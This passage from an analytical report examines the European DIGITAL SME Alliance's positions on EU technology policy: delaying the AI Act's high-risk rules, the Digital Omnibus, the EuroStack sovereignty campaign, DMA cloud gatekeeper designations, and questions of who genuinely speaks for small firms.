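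Toffaletti told critics of delay that his plan "doesn't weaken the AI Act", because rules that firms can follow protect people better than rules they cannot. This fairly answers the charge that he wanted to abandon the rules. But it does not help someone who applies for a job before the rules take effect, and he did not mention such people in the op-ed.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, four weeks after the op-ed. Toffaletti probably had little influence on the timing, since the Commission's general call for evidence had closed on 14 October and a separate survey, answered by 106 SMEs, had closed on 16 October. The alliance could have made the same points through these channels.

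The Commission's reasoning was close to Toffaletti's. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it said that late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities had made the burden heavier than it expected. It proposed to issue a formal decision confirming when enough support was available. The rules for uses such as recruitment would start six months after that decision, and those for AI in regulated products would start after twelve. Unlike Toffaletti, the Commission added final start dates. It also required less support than he did, since its own guidelines could count and it did not make sandboxes a condition.

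The European Commission wrote that the change would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements stayed the same. The requirements do stay the same, but the change still alters that effect during the months in which nobody has to meet them.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

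| | Toffaletti's op-ed | Alliance's joint letter | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the delay | SMEs | All companies | All companies | All companies |
| What must be ready first | All standards, sandboxes and guidance | The same | Enough standards, specifications or guidelines | Nothing; the dates are fixed |
| Time to prepare after that | At least six months | At least six months | Six months, or twelve for regulated products | Not applicable |
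| Start for uses such as recruitment | No date | August 2027 at the earliest | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |

The new date for recruitment software is sixteen months later than the old one and four months later than the minimum in the joint letter. For AI inside regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Small firms got a long delay, but the rules will now start even if the tools aren't ready. The main point of Toffaletti's proposal was to tie the deadline to the tools. To give firms six months with every standard, the Commission would have to cite the last one by the beginning of June 2027.

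The sandboxes cannot meet his test even if every government opens one on time. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the new law gives member states until 2 August 2027 to do so. That is a year later than the original deadline and only four months before the rules for recruitment software apply. Toffaletti's count of one working sandbox dates from May 2025 and is hard to update, but the extension suggests that many countries would not have been ready in August 2026.

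The law also includes an EU-level sandbox, which the Commission planned to open from 2028. It is for systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model and those embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. It will not be much use to the CV firm, because a firm that uses another company's model has to go to its national sandbox.

The law also helps small mid-caps, which are too big to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, these companies now share the SMEs' simplified documentation, lighter penalties and privileged access to sandboxes. The Commission's reason was that a growing firm should not face the full rules as soon as it stops being an SME. Toffaletti had not asked for this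 in the op-ed, and where sandbox places are scarce, a firm with 40 staff may now have to compete for one with a company of 700. The Commission also proposed letting all SMEs, not only microenterprises, meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, which was more useful to smaller firms.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed the November proposal. Its *Digital Omnibus* lists the delay and the EU-level sandbox as concrete progress and describes the package as "small but meaningful steps". In EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025), SMEunited, another small-business association, praised the Commission for waiting until standards and guidance were ready. Both were responding to the version that still tied the start of the rules to the readiness of those tools. The alliance's statement quotes Grün and not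 Toffaletti, who does not seem to have commented publicly on the fixed dates in the final law.

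## How does he link small firms' burden to Europe's dependence on large technology companies?

In 2022 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had a second reason, besides cost, for wanting model providers to carry duties under the AI Act. The few companies that make general-purpose models are not European, so the alliance argued that a law that burdened their small customers would also set back Europe's "digital sovereignty".

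The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Would you like to join the EuroStack initiative?* defines digital sovereignty as Europe's ability to control its digital future by developing its own technology, relying less on foreign suppliers and keeping markets fair. This does not require Europe to make everything itself. Toffaletti seems to share that view, since he proposed working with India on a "Euro-India Stack" in an op-ed the Alliance published around early 2025.

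In Toffaletti's account, a few American companies own the leading models, the data centres that run them and many of the platforms through which software reaches customers. Small firms that build on these have to accept the owners' prices and terms, and often send them data. If the law then puts the cost of compliance on the small firms, fewer of them will grow into competitors, and Europe will depend even more on the same suppliers.

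The alliance illustrates the danger with the case of the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft has denied that it stopped serving the court.

Toffaletti's argument is weakest where it links compliance costs to dependence. If the AI Act moved every duty it could from the CV-sorting firm to its American model provider, the firm would save money but still rent an American model. It might even have less reason to switch, because the American model would come with much of the compliance work already done. Shifting duties would not create a European supplier. The alliance looks to competition law and public spending for that.

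### The paper on generative AI and competition

In an unsigned paper on competition in generative AI, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance says developers need data, algorithms, computing power, specialised skills and digital platforms. It says that often only the largest companies have the money and expertise for these. The alliance expects those companies to make their systems hard to connect to others', favour their own products and use their data to stay ahead. For example, a cloud company could add its own CV-sorting tool to the office software that recruiters already use, and the firm of 40 would then be competing with its own supplier.

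CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, views the market more favourably than the alliance does. Its *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), which draws on a study it commissioned, describes the market as dynamic, with varied business models and a number of new entrants. The German think tank cep, which had warned about high fixed costs and switching costs, later found that events had confirmed several of its predictions and complicated others. AI start-ups attracted $192.7 billion in investment in the first three quarters of 2025. But new companies can enter the market for models and still rent their computing power from the same few cloud companies, so a crowded market for models does not refute the alliance's point about inputs.

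The alliance's proposed remedies were investigating partnerships between AI companies, designating AI-related "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and supporting digital commons, which are shared resources such as open models.

Merger law has limited the first remedy. In January 2024 the European Commission (2024) said it was examining agreements between large digital companies and AI developers, and checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. In June, Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, so the merger rules did not apply. *Prevent Big Tech's takeover of genAI*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, explains that the rules require "decisive influence", which a minority stake usually does not give.

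The second has gone further, though for cloud computing, not models. The DMA restricts how gatekeepers run certain listed services, such as search engines and operating systems. For instance, they may not favour their own products and must let users take their data elsewhere. On 25 June 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers, although both fall below the law's user and revenue thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Part of its reasoning was close to the alliance's. It found that AI tools had become a decisive factor when companies choose a cloud supplier, and that much of the new demand for AI stays with the two leaders, as reported in TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*. Dobler (2026) reported in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure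 im November zu Gatekeepern erklären* that the Commission planned to make the designations final in November. The companies would then have six months to comply.

AI models are a harder case because the DMA has no category for them. The EU's digital regulators acknowledged in the DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they still need to clarify how far the law covers AI services. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*, the European Commission could treat some chatbots as virtual assistants, which the DMA already lists, or investigate whether AI needs a new category. In its 2026 review of the law, the Commission decided it was too early for legislative changes. This also postponed action on the alliance's other demands, such as a ban on pre-installed apps.

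The cloud designations could make it easier for the CV firm to move its data and software to another host, but they would not require its model provider to offer better terms.

### EuroStack and the Apply AI Strategy

EuroStack, the campaign for European-made digital infrastructure, started in September 2024. It now has a not-for-profit foundation, chaired by the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (HiPEAC's *By not controlling our critical digital infrastructure, we have ceded control*). A "stack" is the set of layers a digital service needs, from chips and data centres to applications.

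Toffaletti was involved early in the EuroStack campaign. *#EuroStack* (Berjon, Caffarra and colleagues, 2025), the campaign's pitch to policymakers, names him as one of six contributors. It starts from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which blamed much of Europe's low growth on its failure to benefit fully from the digital revolution. Toffaletti is also an additional contributor to a longer study, *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025), whose figure that Europe imports over 80% of its digital infrastructure and technologies is often cited in the debate. In May 2025 he spoke for the European DIGITAL SME Alliance on a conference panel about whether Europe's approach to data sovereignty helps or hinders its competitiveness.

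An open letter to the Commission, which the alliance supported, sets out the campaign's demands most clearly. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Competitive Digital Markets*, the signatories wanted requirements for public bodies to buy European technology, common standards so that smaller suppliers can combine their services, and a Sovereign Infrastructure Fund. Nearly 100 companies and associations signed, including Airbus, Dassault Systèmes, OVHcloud and Proton (European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *European industry demands EuroStack to power EU competitiveness*).

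Some of these allies opposed the alliance over the AI Act. A large European manufacturer and a small software firm can both want a European cloud but disagree about who should carry the Act's duties. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, Airbus's chairman, René Obermann, helped start a 2023 letter in which 150 European companies objected to heavy regulation of foundation models. The alliance wanted strict rules for the largest of those models.

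The Commission took up part of the programme on 8 October 2025 with its Apply AI Strategy, which puts €1 billion of EU money towards the use of AI in ten areas, including healthcare, energy and defence. The strategy favours European and open-source models, especially in the public sector, which partly meets the alliance's request for a digital commons. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy Enhancing opportunities for European startups and SMEs* adds that more than 200 European Digital Innovation Hubs will help match European AI suppliers with customers. It also promises model contract terms to reduce small firms' risks.

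The European DIGITAL SME Alliance called the strategy "a real step forward" but objected that nothing in it requires anyone to buy European. In its paper *The Apply AI Strategy*, the alliance asked the Commission to reserve public funding for AI that is European-owned, European-governed and runs on European infrastructure. Otherwise, it warned, taxpayers could subsidise foreign systems.

That condition could exclude some of the firms the alliance set out to protect in 2022. The CV firm is European, but its product runs on an American model, probably in an American company's data centre. The alliance did not say whether such a product would qualify. If not, the firm would have to change its supplier to benefit.

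### What would it cost, and who would pay?

Critics put the price of a European stack at more than €5 trillion. The figure comes from a technology lobby group, which added up what Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had spent on research and infrastructure. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Debunking EuroStack Myths* makes the fair point that nobody proposes to rebuild all six companies. It instead cites an estimate of about €300 billion over ten years, from think tanks such as CEPS.

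The alliance overstates the yearly cost of its own plan tenfold. It equates the €300 billion with 1.6% of the EU's GDP "annually", but that is the share of a single year's GDP. Spread over ten years, the cost is about 0.16% a year. The total is still 300 times the budget of the Apply AI Strategy.

The alliance also says that dependence already costs European businesses more than €260 billion a year. If this figure counts what they pay American suppliers, most of the money goes to software and computing that they use. European suppliers would charge for these too, so switching would save only the difference in price or quality.

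The alliance answers the charge of protectionism by saying that it wants "diversification, not isolation" and would not ban foreign technology. Private customers could indeed go on buying what they like, but a rule that reserves public funding for European-owned companies discriminates by nationality even if every foreign product stays on sale. There is also a risk of retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that enforce digital rules such as the DMA. Fermigier (2025), a EuroStack board member, treats the threat in *Fact from Fiction* as proof that dependence gives Washington leverage, but it is also a reason to expect that Europe would be penalised for reducing that dependence.

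The objection that matters most to small firms concerns quality. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that Google has funded for at least one report on EU digital rules, argues that European institutions would replace the best and cheapest cloud services with "fragmented, high-cost alternatives". The alliance says that European suppliers already compete on price and that the cost argument "frequently collapses" when buyers compare like with like, but it cites no such comparison. Its better argument is that European suppliers lack customers, not talent, and that public contracts would let them grow. But that would take time, and until then buyers would have to accept any gap in quality.

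The alliance answers those who think Europe has already lost the race in AI models by pointing out that many of today's leading AI companies did not exist ten years ago. This is a good reason for Europe to keep competing, but it also supports CCIA Europe's view that newcomers can still break into the market.

### Who speaks for small firms?

In its 2022 statement on general-purpose AI, the alliance accused large technology companies of lobbying through "shell organisations" that pose as representatives of start-ups and SMEs. It based the accusation on a letter that three members of the European Parliament had sent to the Parliament's president that July, and did not name any of the organisations.

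The clearest documented case is the Connected Commerce Council (3C), which sent members of the Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small firms during the DMA negotiations. When journalists contacted those firms, most did not remember signing. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that a lobbying firm ran 3C and that Google paid for its work in the EU. 3C replied that it discloses the partnership on its website.

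ACT | The App Association, which says it represents small technology companies, confirmed in 2023 that half of its $13.5 million budget came from Apple, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Former employees told Bloomberg that Apple had a dominant role in shaping its positions. ACT and Allied for Startups, which receives money from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, both deny that their sponsors have any say in their positions.

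The alliance's charge is better documented for two earlier laws, the DMA and the Digital Services Act, than for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* does, however, describe "covert groups" at work on the AI Act.

Toffaletti made a similar accusation under his own name in 2024, when he commented on Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that one in five people registered for the Commission's DMA workshops had a link to a gatekeeper, and that most had not disclosed it. He said that large technology companies use "a wide range of shady practices" and that the EU institutions are unprepared to stop them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Uncovering Big Tech Lobbying* later overstated the finding, claiming that more than 20% of participants failed to disclose their affiliations. One in five was the share who had a link, and some of them had disclosed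 it.

Membership figures do not show whether DIGITALEUROPE or the alliance better represents small firms. DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include large American companies, represents "over 45,000" digital companies, according to *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl*, the European Commission's biography of that group's director general. The alliance claims to represent almost the same number.

A better test is which firms would benefit from what a group asks for. In 2025 ACT | The App Association argued that the third draft of the Code of Practice effectively held SMEs to the same standards as the largest developers. It objected that a small developer unable to test its model as rigorously as a leading scientific journal would require would have to negotiate an alternative with the AI Office. It asked for templates and simpler procedures. The complaint is reasonable whoever funds ACT. But the testing rule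 was in the chapter for makers of the most advanced models, so relaxing it would not help the CV firm, which needs information about a model somebody else made.

The alliance passes this test on documentation but less clearly on sovereignty. Corporate Europe Observatory says the alliance takes no money from large technology companies. But it takes part in EU-funded projects, including one on generative AI skills and a €4 million project to train public buyers, so it has a financial relationship with the institutions it lobbies. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tech Sovereignty Award* page shows that it also offers labels such as "Software Made in Europe" and runs a catalogue of European products. The labels and catalogue would become more valuable if public bodies had to buy European. Grün's software company, Grün Group, signed the EuroStack letter.

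The alliance is open about these interests, an important difference from 3C. But they are the interests of small firms that sell technology, while most small firms only buy it. SMEunited, which represents small businesses of all kinds, also welcomed the Apply AI Strategy, but for different reasons. In *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), SMEunited's president, Petri Salminen, noted that only 12.6% of SMEs use AI and said the obstacles were a lack of skills, limited money and too few products designed for small firms.
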